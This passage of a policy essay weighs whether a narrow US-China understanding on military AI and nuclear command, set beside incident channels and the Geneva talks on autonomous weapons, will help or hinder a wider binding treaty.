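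This seems the right standard for the incident channel. If a drone malfunctions and sinks a patrol boat, a prompt message that nobody ordered the attack could be very valuable, even if neither side has accepted any limit on drones. The channel could also support a later limit, as the annual naval meetings did for the Incidents at Sea agreement. But its value depends on whether anyone answers and whether the other side believes the answer. Xiao argues that any such measure between the two countries has to overcome the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look threatening to the other. A state can suspect that a reported malfunction was really a test of its defences.

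Lonergan's description fits the Shenzhen understanding less well. As Bessent told it, the understanding limits what armed forces may do, though it has no more legal force than a conversation.

Analysts at Perry World House are more hopeful. They want nuclear risk reduction to "piggyback" on AI, because concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation while nuclear arms control has stalled. If that happened, the Lima statement would lead to safer handling of nuclear weapons, but perhaps not to wider limits on military AI.

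Campaigners for a treaty, such as Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, want binding rules that apply to every state and do not accept voluntary promises as a substitute. To them, private understandings between great powers look like part of the problem, because Trump and Xi can take credit for keeping humans in charge without consulting the countries where others will use these weapons, and a later president can drop the promise without having to withdraw from a treaty. The timing in November also discouraged them. Trump and Xi met on the Thursday of the Geneva review conference, and by that evening delegates were already discussing weaker alternatives to a mandate for treaty negotiations. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the same day.

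But the timing does not show that the understanding took the place of a treaty. The United States had proposed its non-binding text on 4 November, two weeks before Shenzhen, and had voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025. Russia, which resisted negotiations at least as firmly, had no part in the bilateral understanding. Both governments would probably have blocked a treaty anyway. They had very little political will for one, so a narrow agreement could not have reduced it much.

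The risk that a narrow agreement will take the place of a wider one is greater in countries that want a treaty. Roughly a hundred governments supported binding negotiations in Geneva. If some of them decide that the United States and China are handling the matter, or that a protocol without those two is pointless, it will be harder to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines.

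### What would show which effect is at work?

The next few years should offer some evidence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text that included Bessent's sentence would be an advance on Shenzhen, and one that defined "major" would be a much larger advance. If defence officials join the AI dialogue and begin to discuss AI in nuclear warning systems, the two governments will have moved from the part of the nuclear problem that was easy to disavow to a part where they have something to lose. More meetings about testing commercial models would be useful for other reasons, but they would not show that the Lima statement had led to wider military limits.

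Evidence that narrow agreements take the place of wider ones would come from the arguments governments make. When experts resume work in Geneva in March 2027, American or Chinese delegates might cite Shenzhen to argue that a protocol is unnecessary. Britain, France and the United States did something similar in 2025, when they restated their own promise on nuclear decisions while voting against a broader resolution. The evidence would be stronger if states that had supported a treaty began to make the same argument, because their position would have changed. Another warning sign would be a government promising its armed forces more money for autonomous weapons in return for accepting a narrow limit, much as Kennedy promised underground tests.

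A lack of progress towards a wider agreement by 2030 would not prove that the narrow one had blocked it, since the wider treaties on nuclear tests and chemical weapons came 33 and 21 years after narrower ones. But military AI is changing much faster than those weapons did, and by the time a wider limit arrives in the 2040s, armies may already have organised themselves around the weapons it was meant to prevent.
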